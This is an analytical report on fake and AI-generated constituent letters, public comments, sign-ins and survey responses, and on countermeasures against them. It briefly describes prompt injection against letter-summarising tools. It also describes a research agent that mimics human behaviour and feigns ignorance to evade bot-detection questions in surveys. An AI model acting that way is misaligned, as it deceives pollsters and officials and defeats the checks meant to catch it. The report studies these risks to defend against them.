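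Republicans' higher rate of contact can't fully explain why members overestimate support for conservative views. Suppose a district is split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, and 80% of the Republicans and 30% of the Democrats hold some conservative view. True support is 55%. If about 62% of the people who contact their member are Republicans, support among that group is about 61%, so the member would be off by 6 points. Errors of 20 or 30 points must have other causes too. One may be that people with the strongest views write most often. Gun owners, for example, were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact officials, and gun owners in the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely.

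Politicians may also assume that voters agree with them. Alexander Furnas of Northwestern University found this tendency among unelected government officials, lobbyists and media figures, according to a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. It would help explain the Republicans' large errors, but not why Democrats also overestimated how conservative their voters were.

The direction of the bias may have changed since 2014. In Neblo's 2025 survey, 25% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans said they had contacted their member of Congress. That difference could be due to chance in a sample of about 1,000 people, but there is no sign of the higher Republican contact rate seen in 2008. Broockman and Skovron expected that protest against Donald Trump might shift politicians' perceptions. They also found no similar bias in older, more limited data from 1958, 1992 and 2000.

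None of these errors required fake accounts. In 2009 groups affiliated with the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, brought real constituents to politicians' town hall meetings to voice strong opposition to President Obama's plans. In 2014 many politicians would have been ready to believe an operator of fake accounts who exaggerated opposition to gun control.

### Offering legislators accurate data

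Giving politicians better information seems an obvious remedy, and it has worked at least once. Broockman and Skovron describe an experiment by Butler and Nickerson in which legislators who received data on opinion in their districts voted more in line with it. The effect was especially large among Republicans, as one would expect if they had misjudged opinion the most.

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports two later field experiments with 2,346 sitting US legislators. Kalla and Porter invited legislators to open an online dashboard that showed their constituents' opinions, using data from a large 2016 survey. Despite a lot of outreach, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

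Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. But legislators also get a lot of unsolicited email and may not trust a link from researchers they have never met, which could explain why so few looked at the dashboard. Such low use also makes it hard to tell whether the data helped. If seeing the dashboard had cut a legislator's error by 10 points, but only 2.3% looked, the average error among everyone invited would have fallen by 0.23 points. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators the information directly, which may be why it had an effect.

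Experts often advise officials to guard against astroturfing by checking suspicious letters against polls. In Broockman and Skovron's survey, politicians who reported taking more polls were not significantly more accurate about public opinion than others. For the check to work, the poll has to be good and someone in the office has to believe it over the letters.

### How many comments get an office's attention

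Even if a legislator never looks at social media data, an aide may read the comments on the office's posts. The Congressional Management Foundation's *#SocialCongress 2015* (2015) reports on 116 responses from congressional staff in the summer of 2014. Fewer than 10 similar comments on a social media post were enough to get the office's attention according to 35% of respondents, and another 45% said it took between 10 and 30, so 30 comments would be enough for 80% of them. The Israeli contractor Stoic, which had hundreds of fake accounts, could have posted several times that many.

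Two other survey results also favour an operator. Staff were less likely to review comments that arrived long after the office's post, which gives an advantage to software that can respond within seconds. Only 36% agreed that most posts contained enough information to tell whether the author was a constituent.

However, an office that notices 30 comments may not change how the member votes. Staff may mention the comments at a meeting, write a reply or decide that an advocacy group sent them. Many respondents thought constituents' views on social media would have "some" influence on a member who hadn't made a firm decision. But they were describing how they thought their office behaved, and nobody checked what happened after real comments came in.

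The sample is also small, with only 116 responses. Even if it were random, the 35% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Staff who answer a survey about social media are also probably keener on it than their colleagues. Two of the three sponsors, the public affairs firm DCI Group and the advocacy software company VoterVoice, benefit if clients believe that messages to Congress work.

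The survey is now 12 years old, and social media has changed a great deal since. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) is newer, but its survey covered civility, capacity and how well Congress functions. Its 138 respondents, all senior staff, were only about 5% of the more than 2,700 people invited.

Neblo notes that emails, online polls and petition forms, which most people who contact Congress use, can look less authentic to congressional staff because they take so little effort. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* describes a clear decline in the effect of identical emails from campaign groups. It cites a survey by Samantha McDonald, then a doctoral student, which covered only junior staff and so doesn't show what senior policy advisers think. Staff also have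 to recognise the template to discount these emails, which is harder when an LLM has varied the wording.

Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which even a few dozen calls from constituents affected how legislators voted. These experiments are better evidence of influence than any survey of staff because they measured actual votes. But the calls came from constituents, and an office that asked for an address might treat a call from an impostor differently.

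### Letters written by GPT-3

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators' offices would answer machine-written letters. They sent 32,398 emails to state legislators across the US, according to their account in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023) puts the number of state legislators at 7,132, which gives an average of between four and five emails each.

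Undergraduates wrote letters that took a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health or education. The researchers then gave 12 of the letters, one for each side of each issue, to GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, and had it generate 100 new letters for each of the 12 positions. A computer program sent out the letters, alternating between those written by humans and those written by GPT-3.

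*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) found that lawmakers' offices replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The 1.9-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but small in practice. If each kind made up half of the emails, the students' emails got about 2,800 replies and GPT-3's about 2,500.

Since the students' letters also came from pretend constituents, the experiment compared two kinds of fake letters. It didn't measure how often offices answer real constituents, so the results don't show whether staff ignored some of the students' letters because they looked suspicious.

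On gun control and health, GPT-3's letters and the students' letters had virtually identical reply rates. On education, GPT-3's reply rate was slightly higher, though the difference could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was lower, by up to about 4 percentage points. Kreps and Kriner conclude that on the first three issues, offices could hardly distinguish GPT-3's letters from human ones.

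That conclusion is a little too strong. If the emails were spread evenly, each issue had about 2,700 letters of each kind, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points on the difference between them. A real one-point disadvantage for GPT-3 on gun control could have gone undetected. The differences between issues may also reflect the particular letters the students wrote, because the model learned from only two examples per issue.

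Kreps and Kriner noticed that GPT-3 had trouble keeping to a consistent right-wing position on gun control, yet its letters on that issue got as many replies as the students' did. Perhaps few of the letters were muddled, or some offices may have replied without reading closely, in which case the reply rate isn't a good measure of how convincing the letters were.

The reply rate is an even weaker measure of influence. The researchers reasonably assumed that a busy legislator wouldn't answer a letter that was clearly robotic. But an office can send its standard paragraph on gun control to anyone who asks, without believing that the letter represents the district. An aide can also count a letter in the week's tally without answering it. The experiment didn't measure how legislators voted or what they thought their voters wanted.

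Researchers could test influence more directly by sending different numbers of fake letters to different legislators' offices and then asking the legislators to estimate opinion in their districts. But if the letters changed those estimates, the researchers would have misled elected officials about real decisions, and an ethics board would probably not approve that.

After the experiment, legislators told the researchers how they spotted fakes. Some letters had no local details, and others didn't sound like their constituents. One began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." A few legislators represented districts so small that they could identify a fake from the name alone, which members of Congress can't do because they have far more constituents.

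GPT-3 is long outdated. A current model is very unlikely to mistakenly describe Rebecca Johnson as a father, and it can look up the local school budget before writing a complaint about it. Machine-written letters would therefore probably do at least as well as students' letters today. But staff had little reason in 2020 to suspect that a computer had written to them. They now have plenty of reason, and may have become less inclined to answer anyone. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study wider effects of this kind, including what happens when people know that letters to politicians may come from AI.

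Many AI-written letters also have a real constituent behind them. McCabe describes legislators who answer a constituent's arguments and eventually realise that a language model is writing the replies and a person is relaying the messages. That person may still live in the district, vote there and agree with every word. An aide who discards every letter that sounds like AI will discard some real voters' opinions, because a letter's style doesn't show who sent it.

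### News stories and supporters' posts

Officials also learn about online opinion from articles that present posts as public opinion, as US news outlets did with the IRA's tweets. These articles leave out most of the details that might have raised doubts, such as the account's age, its few followers and the 40 other posts it published that morning. If three outlets quote the same persona, or three personas run by one operator, an aide may mistake the quotes for independent evidence of the public mood.

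The effect of such an article depends partly on who reads the outlet. Tremayne (2026), in *Members of Congress and the pictures in their heads*, examined which of 35 news outlets members of Congress followed on Twitter. Most followed outlets that matched their party. Democrats clustered around the centre-left, while Republicans were more spread out and further from the centre. A fake post that gets into an outlet popular with one party could therefore reach many of that party's members without the other party seeing it.

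Members who followed more partisan outlets also cast more partisan votes, and a small part of this relationship remained after Tremayne controlled for their ideology. This is weak evidence that the news they followed changed their votes, because members may not read the outlets they follow, and a measure of ideology never captures everything that makes a member both read partisan news and vote with the party.

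Legislators may also pick up issues directly from what people post. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied tweets by members of Congress and the public from the 2013–2014 Congress. They used software to sort the tweets by topic, then tested statistically whether a rise in one group's attention to a topic predicted a later rise in the other's. Legislators were more likely to follow the public's attention than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage. They responded more to their own supporters than to the general public.

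This suggests that an operator might be more effective posing as a legislator's supporters than as a cross-section of voters. Persuading a Republican senator that Republican voters are angry about a bill could take fewer accounts than faking a national majority, and the senator may care more about those voters' views. The study didn't test this. It measured which issues legislators discussed, not which side they took, and one group's posts can predict another's without causing them. For example, if a court ruling is due on Friday, campaigners may start posting on Wednesday and senators on Friday, both because of the ruling.

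### AI summaries of constituents' letters

Congressional offices are getting AI tools of their own. The Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the record of a hearing in December 2025, reports that 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that every House office could have them from January 2026. Ken Ward, who runs the House's digital services, told the committee that developers had pitched tools that September which used AI to identify constituents' sentiment, sort messages and show the results in real time. He also imagined that a member invited to cosponsor a bill might see, alongside the invitation, data on which constituents supported and opposed it.

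The rules may not yet allow much of this with ordinary chatbots. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a congressional aide who used Claude to run the office's communications budget. The aide believed that "you're still not supposed to put constituent data into AI" but admitted not knowing all the rules.

In *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, Rymon (2025) reviews research on AI in democratic representation and finds that AI makes mass deliberation possible but also challenges legitimacy and accountability. One danger is that officials will trust an AI summary of letters because it is accurate. Developers can check a tool by comparing its summaries with the letters, but this doesn't test it against manipulation. If most of the letters are fake, an accurate summary will report the opinion in them as the majority view. Agencies that use AI to summarise consultation responses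 face the same problem, and investigators have already found large-scale fraud in consultations.

Summaries can also make fakes harder to notice. An aide who reads only that "constituents are worried about gun rights" won't see that the letter from Rebecca Johnson describes her as a single father. An operator could also attack the summarizing software by hiding instructions in a letter, such as telling the model to describe opposition to the bill as overwhelming, which security researchers call prompt injection.

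AI tools could also help, because software can compare every letter with all the others. It might detect that 60 differently worded letters arrived within an hour and made the same three points in the same order. An intern reading them one by one over several days would probably miss this pattern.

Developers can measure which of these effects is larger before an office relies on a tool. They could take a set of letters from senders they know are real, add growing numbers of AI-written fakes, and record how many fakes it takes to change the majority view in the tool's summary. They would also need to count the genuine letters that the tool wrongly sets aside, since organised campaigns by real people produce bursts of similar mail too. A successful demonstration at a developers' event doesn't measure either of these.

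At the House hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Stephanie Bice, asked how an office could be sure that it was hearing from constituents in online town halls. Neblo answered that organisers invite each participant and send them a verified link. Someone could pass the link on, but Neblo thought this happened rarely, if at all. Ordinary email has no such check, and summarising the inbox can't add one.

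## Fake comments, letters and survey answers in policy decisions

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and respond to them in the final version. Commenters don't have to identify themselves, and agencies aren't required to verify the names they receive and mostly don't. This makes it easy to send malattributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not write or approve them.

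The best measure of how common fake comments are comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), GAO drew random samples of comments that 10 agencies had received on proposals open for comment between 2013 and 2017, then emailed the listed senders to ask whether they had submitted them. Depending on the agency, 48% to 87% confirmed that they had and 5% to 30% said they had not, with margins of error of up to 9 percentage points.

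A denial doesn't prove forgery, because some comments were years old and people forget filling in a campaign group's form. The survey could also miss forgeries. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so the auditors couldn't check them. And a forger who supplies their own address can confirm the comment when asked.

### Eighteen million fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules. According to Arbel (2021), the broadband industry had already sued to stop the rules and lost. The consultation drew more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated them and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) gives the breakdown:

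| Source | Fake comments | Position on the rules | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that the broadband industry funded | 8.5 million | Repeal | Real consumers, without consent |
| One 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Keep | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Keep | Invented |

The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. A group called Broadband for America ran it, and Common Dreams (2021) lists AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast among its members. The group hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to recruit supporters with gift cards and other prizes. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead.

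James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. But a client that wants millions of comments and doesn't check them gives its contractors an incentive to invent them. Three of the lead generators agreed to a $4.4 million settlement, slightly more than the whole campaign cost. Some of the firms had also sent over a million comments and messages to other agencies and officials.

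The student used automated software to submit nearly as many comments as a $4.2 million campaign. His comments did less harm to individuals because his commenters didn't exist. The lead generators used the names of real people, who now appear in a federal record as supporters of a policy they may have opposed.

In total, 9.3 million fake comments supported keeping the net neutrality rules and 8.5 million supported repeal, so the fakes would have shifted a simple count slightly towards keeping them. The FCC repealed the rules anyway, in a 3–2 vote along party lines. The three Republicans would almost certainly have voted the same way without any fake comments.

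The fake comments may still have helped the industry that paid for them. James's report, quoted by Common Dreams, concluded that many of the comments provided "cover" for the repeal. If 3.5 million of about 4 million genuine comments (88%) supported the rules, adding the fakes from both sides would lower support to 59%, making a lopsided response look divided. An official who already wants to repeal a rule can cite that apparent division without being fooled by the fake comments.

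### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The vote on gas appliances in Southern California was closer and harder to predict. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the region's air pollution regulator, considered two rules on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 per furnace and $50 per water heater, and set sales targets for electric models. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

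The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that markets itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The board rejected the rules 7–5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the case using public records.

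The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. The article itself notes that it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick offers "artificial intelligence message assistance" that helps people write individual letters instead of signing a form letter. A homeowner who dislikes the rules and sends a letter the software drafted has expressed a real opinion. But the same software could send letters in the names of people who never used it, and the two kinds of letter would look alike.

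The district's staff grew suspicious of the emails' language and metadata. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the staff contacted roughly 175 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who hadn't written could be from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because 170 people didn't answer. Somebody who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than somebody who sent an email and forgot about it, and an invented person can't reply at all. The check establishes only that between 3 and 173 of the 175 had not written. Three denials are enough to justify a proper investigation.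 The district itself concluded that it had too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant in Southern California, has taken credit for the campaign. In a statement to the Times, he described CiviClick as a way to tell residents about the rules' high cost and make it easy for them to write to the board. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade publication that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about one in 25 sent a message. Neither account explains why three of the five people who answered did not know about the emails sent in their names.

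Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm with more than 100 clients. One of them is Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company, and the gas company publicly opposed the rules. This connection doesn't show that Sempra or the gas company funded the emails.

People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Two members switching sides would have reversed the result, so the emails didn't need to have a large effect. But the board had several other reasons to hesitate:

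- In the weeks before the vote Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules.
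- About 250 people joined the board meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of upgrading their homes and about the strain on the power grid.

Local governments and a federal prosecutor can pressure board members in ways that an unknown emailer can't. To show that the emails decided the vote, somebody would have to identify at least two members who would have voted yes without them. The emails may well have made a difference in a vote this close, but the other pressures could easily have produced the same result.

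Planning Magazine reports a similar complaint in the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI tools allegedly fabricated comments to the air district in the names of real residents, who deny having commented on its pollution rules. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supports such rules, called for the state attorney general to investigate. Government Technology reports that a campaign in the Bay Area used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. Neither account estimates how many comments were false or establishes who paid for them, so it is too early to treat the Bay Area as a second confirmed case. In North Carolina, county commissioners grew suspicious of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline. A Sierra Club official traced the emails to CiviClick.

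Planning Magazine also mentions a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing projects and then automatically objects to every project under review. The objectors are real people, but a planner who reads an objection to a particular block of flats may assume that its author has looked at the plans, or at least knows where the flats would go.

### A record number of names against a tax

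In Washington State, people can record their position on a bill by entering their name on the legislature's website and choosing "pro" or "con", without writing anything else. In February 2026 more than 61,000 people signed in against Senate Bill 6346 before its Senate hearing. The bill proposed a 9.9% tax on annual income above $1 million. State Republicans called it the most unpopular bill in the state's history and, in their bulletin *Sign in to Oppose the Income Tax...Again!* (2026), urged people to sign in against it again for the House hearing on 24 February.

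The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* reported over 100,000 sign-ins against the state income tax bill before the House hearing, and credited a grassroots call to action. But some of the people listed hadn't signed in. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that they included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill and whose name appeared twice. Adam Glickman, a union leader who strongly supported the tax, learned that he was listed as signing in against it at 4:32 one morning, when he was asleep.

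April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House Finance Committee, responded to the complaints in a statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026). She said that an initial review had found "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data", that the chief clerk's office was investigating, and that the state attorney general's office knew about the problem. The statement does not name anyone responsible.

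The label "fraudulent or duplicate" covers very different kinds of sign-ins. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that nearly 200 people contacted Berg's office about false sign-ins, after which staff used a simple text search to find repeated names. Such a search also finds different people who share a name. If 800 people called John Smith live in the state and one in 60 signs in, the list will contain about 13 of them. The search also finds people who clicked twice because the page was slow, but it misses a forger who takes names from a directory and uses each one once.

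Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax, counted 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, and confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins. Even if all 22,251 were fake, more than 75,000 of the reported House sign-ins would remain. *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, objects that the group examined only the sign-ins against the bill. This is a fair objection to using duplicates as evidence that one side cheated. If the supporters' list had the same rate of duplicates, the cause might be a badly designed form, though that wouldn't explain the cases of Hunt and Glickman.

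Republicans pointed out that the website blocks bots. It uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from software, but a CAPTCHA doesn't check whose name a person types. GeekWire reports that many duplicate names arrived within seconds of each other, which could be a sign of automation.

The sign-ins did not stop the bill, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 30 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington State Millionaires’ Tax Spared From Voter Referendum* (2026). Opponents then put a repeal measure, Initiative 645, on the November ballot. *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the measure failed and its backers conceded. OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026) reports that this was the first time the state's voters had backed an income tax since 1932.

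Disputes over public opinion are rarely followed by a vote on the same question, as this one was. Opinion may have changed in the nine months before the vote, and both sides had campaigned. But the sign-ins would have been a bad guide to the election even if they had all been real, because 100,000 people are little more than 1% of a state of about 8 million, and those who signed did so because a political party had asked them to or because they cared enough to do it unprompted.

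The fraud probably hurt the tax's real opponents most. Berg wrote that it had "called into question every sign in on this bill". Some people evidently expected such doubts, since FOX 13 found comments such as "definitely not a bot" beside names on the list.

### Does the number of comments matter?

An agency official might argue that fake comments can't do much damage because rulemaking isn't a vote. Federal agencies have to consider the substance of a comment, whoever sent it. The number of copies therefore shouldn't matter, and an engineer's good argument should count for more than a slogan sent a million times.

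Most proposed tax rules attract little public interest. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined ten chosen at random, and half had received 11 comments or fewer. But officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also gave two examples of proposals that drew far more. A 2023 proposal on reporting digital asset transactions, such as sales of cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments, and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen has 29,989.

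Interest groups gave their members templates for the hydrogen comments. Some people who commented on digital assets said they had used AI, while others complained that AI-written submissions were spamming the agency. GAO's account of the two consultations mentions no forged names. Both drew a very large number of comments, but the comments appear to have come from real people who had help, which is how commenting is meant to work.

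The Treasury and the IRS issued both rules. Officials said that they had enough staff and that the volume of comments did not substantially change their timetable. Congress later overturned the digital assets rule through a resolution that President Trump signed in April 2025, but GAO doesn't attribute the reversal to the comments. The agencies acted as one would expect if the number of comments alone doesn't sway them. However, GAO did not test whether the final rules had moved towards what the mass commenters wanted, and two rules from one department can't show how the rest of government responds to mass comments.

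Large numbers of comments can cause trouble even when officials ignore the tally. IRS officials hold that they must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI wrote it. An official can read a letter once if 40,000 people send identical copies, but if a language model rewords it 40,000 times, duplicate-detection software works less well and somebody has to check whether any version contains a new argument. At two minutes each, 44,821 comments would take one person about 37 working weeks. An operator could therefore delay a rule, or cause officials to miss an engineer's useful comment, without persuading anybody.

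The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments, but it has no AI features, and officials had used it on only about five proposed rules. They told GAO that they had no way to identify comments written with AI. Legislators' offices had already had trouble telling GPT-3's letters from students' letters in 2020. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. The Treasury refused, saying that its existing guidelines drew on extensive experience and deliberately left officials discretion. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

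Fake comments can also contain fake evidence. If 500 supposed homeowners each describe how much it would cost to rewire an old house for an electric heater, their comments appear to offer evidence about costs as well as opinions. An agency that weighs evidence carefully will give such comments more weight than slogans, so invented experiences may mislead it more easily than a large number of short objections would. Officials can check the claimed costs against contractors' prices, but they can't check every story this way.

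The objection is weaker outside federal agencies. The air district's board has elected and appointed members, who may reasonably care whether the public will accept a rule. State legislators are supposed to care how many of their constituents oppose a tax. The number of opponents is itself a relevant consideration for these decision-makers, so faking it misleads them about something that matters to their decision.

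### AI agents that answer opinion polls

Officials who distrust the comments and letters they receive can commission a poll instead, but this only helps if real people answer it. Many pollsters use online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small payments. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to take such surveys and tested whether the usual safeguards would detect it.

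The agent answered as an invented person with a particular age, education and political outlook, and kept its answers consistent with that background. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its written answers one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. Survey companies mainly rely on attention checks to catch careless people and simple bots, such as logic puzzles or instructions to choose a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8% of these standard checks.

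Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", questions that are easy for an AI system but too hard for nearly any person, so a correct answer probably comes from a machine. The agent avoided detection by claiming not to know the answers. Such questions only catch software that doesn't recognise them as a test, and current language models are good at recognising them.

A very small number of fake answers can change who leads a close poll, just as a few letters can reverse a legislator's mail count. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 fake respondents who all back the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

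Those polls were almost tied, however, so a careful reader would not have made much of who was ahead. The 16 fake responses shift the result by about one point, while the poll's margin of error is about 2.5 points on each candidate's share. As with letters, reversing a clear majority takes many more fakes, although weighting can reduce the number. Pollsters give extra weight to answers from underrepresented groups, so an agent posing as a young man who left school early may count as two or three people.

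Some survey researchers think Westwood overstates the danger. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) agree that survey contamination is substantial, but argue that Westwood and similar papers conflate distinct risks. They posted their reply as a preprint after the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected it. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

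Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that used a Prolific detection tool and found text that was probably not human in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. At a 13th company, the tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Prolific funded the study and has an interest in customers trusting online surveys. The tool may also miss the best agents, which are the ones Westwood is worried about. Still, the difference between the companies suggests that the choice of supplier matters a lot.

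Others argue that the main cheats are still human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman traced many bot-like answers to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. These people traded tips on social networks and bought and sold survey workers' identification numbers.

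The effect of fake survey answers depends on why people submit them. People who click through surveys for money have no reason to favour one side of a tax debate, so their answers mostly add noise. If they make up 1% of a 1,500-person poll, their 15 answers will split roughly at random and hardly change the lead. But if one operator submits all 15 for the trailing side, they can erase a one-point lead. A contamination rate below 1% therefore suggests that ordinary fraud has little effect, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate attack on a particular poll.

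Westwood showed that an agent could do this but did not document a campaign that had done so. An attacker would also have to get enough agents into the right panel and hope that the pollster picked them for the right survey. Verasight, which sells surveys, argues in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that pollsters can fix the problem. Some pollsters already select households at random from lists of postal addresses, so an operator can't volunteer for their polls, though someone selected this way could still hand the questions to a chatbot.

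## Tests of countermeasures and the cost of false alarms

Choosing households at random keeps an operator from volunteering for a poll, but it doesn't stop fake posts or letters. Other remedies act earlier, on the platform where accounts post or at the public body that receives comments, and each of them also burdens someone.

| Remedy | What it interrupts | Evidence so far | Who bears the burden |
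|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts and their likes | Fake popularity | Test purchases of engagement | Real users suspended by mistake |
| Showing where accounts are based | False local identities | One large before-and-after comparison | Travellers, people hiding from governments |
| Labelling likely bots or AI content | Readers' trust in fakes | Experiments on how people react | Real people with a wrong label |
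| Checking commenters' identity | Forged submissions | Little | People without documents, people at risk |
| Confirming a random sample | A misleading tally | GAO's survey of commenters | Agency staff |
| Weighing arguments, not messages | A misleading tally | No direct test of the effect | People who only want to be counted |
| Random polls and citizens' panels | A false picture of opinion | Experiments with legislators | Public budgets |

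### Removing, locating and labelling accounts

Removing a fake account stops its future posts, but in the Riga experiment most of the bought likes and views often remained. Platforms could subtract these when they delete the account. Operators also prepare for removals. According to OpenAI, the people behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign had ChatGPT edit a report on Facebook that recommended having backup accounts and keeping accounts' activity separate so that the platform wouldn't notice the coordination.

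Stricter removal of automated accounts suspends more genuine users by mistake. On a platform with 500 million genuine users, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would suspend 500,000 of them. If an appeal takes two weeks, a user suspended just before a council vote gets their account back too late to comment before the vote.

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region in which each account is based. Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature* explains that X infers the location from where people often connect, so it can be wrong if they have recently travelled or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place. Axios (2025) reported that users in countries with limited freedom of speech can choose to show only their region. The display soon placed some pro-Trump accounts with thousands of followers outside the US, according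 to Fortune (2025). A foreign location alone doesn't show that an account is linked to a government.

X soon withdrew the part of the display that showed where people had created their accounts, because it was unreliable for older accounts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, also said that an outdated method had produced wrong current locations, Social Media Today reported. By then a false claim had spread that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel, and the department had to deny it. Eastern Eye reported that many people who complained about errors in their own location still used the display to accuse others of being foreign operatives.

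Bier promised an update with roughly 99% accuracy, but even that rate could cause many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 accounts claim to be American and 200 of them are really abroad. At 99% accuracy, X would correctly label 198 of the 200, but if every error put an account in the wrong country, it would also show 98 of the 9,800 American accounts as foreign. About a third of the accounts shown as foreign would then be American. Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* quotes Bier's figure of over 360 million uses of the feature since its launch.

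The display seems to have discouraged some impostors. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) followed 8,200 politically relevant accounts that had claimed a US location before the launch. The data covered about 1.3 million original posts and 3.6 million replies, from seven weeks before the launch to 14 weeks after it. Accounts whose claimed location didn't match the display became less active relative to those whose location did.

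This evidence is better than what exists for most remedies, but a study of existing accounts can't show whether their operators opened new ones behind a VPN. The researchers also suggest that the mismatched accounts were a broad mixture that included scammers, and not mainly foreign political operations. The display can't expose domestic campaigns, since a marketing firm in Arizona that posts as worried Arizona voters would have a displayed location that matches its claimed one.

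*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) describes an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in which labeling content as AI-generated made it seem less authentic and made nearby unlabeled content seem more authentic. If a platform labels only half of the AI-written posts in a debate, the other half may gain credibility.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, against X, for €120 million. The Commission said that X sold blue ticks without meaningfully checking buyers' identities, left gaps in its archive of adverts, and put obstacles in the way of outside researchers who wanted data. X challenged the fine in court.

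A reporter or an aide may take a tick as proof that an account belongs to a real person. The fine did not settle whether X does enough against manipulation, and the Commission continued to investigate that question. Eight months later, Nazari and Smirnova were still finding Matryoshka's fake reposts on X. So far, the act has done more to penalise X for hiding information than to reduce the number of bots.

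### What a public body can check

An agency or legislature can screen the comments it receives, even though it can't stop manipulation on X. The simplest identity check is to email the commenter a link and count the comment only if someone clicks it. This would stop a person who enters a stranger's name and real email address, but not one who enters the stranger's name with an email address of their own, which costs almost nothing to set up.

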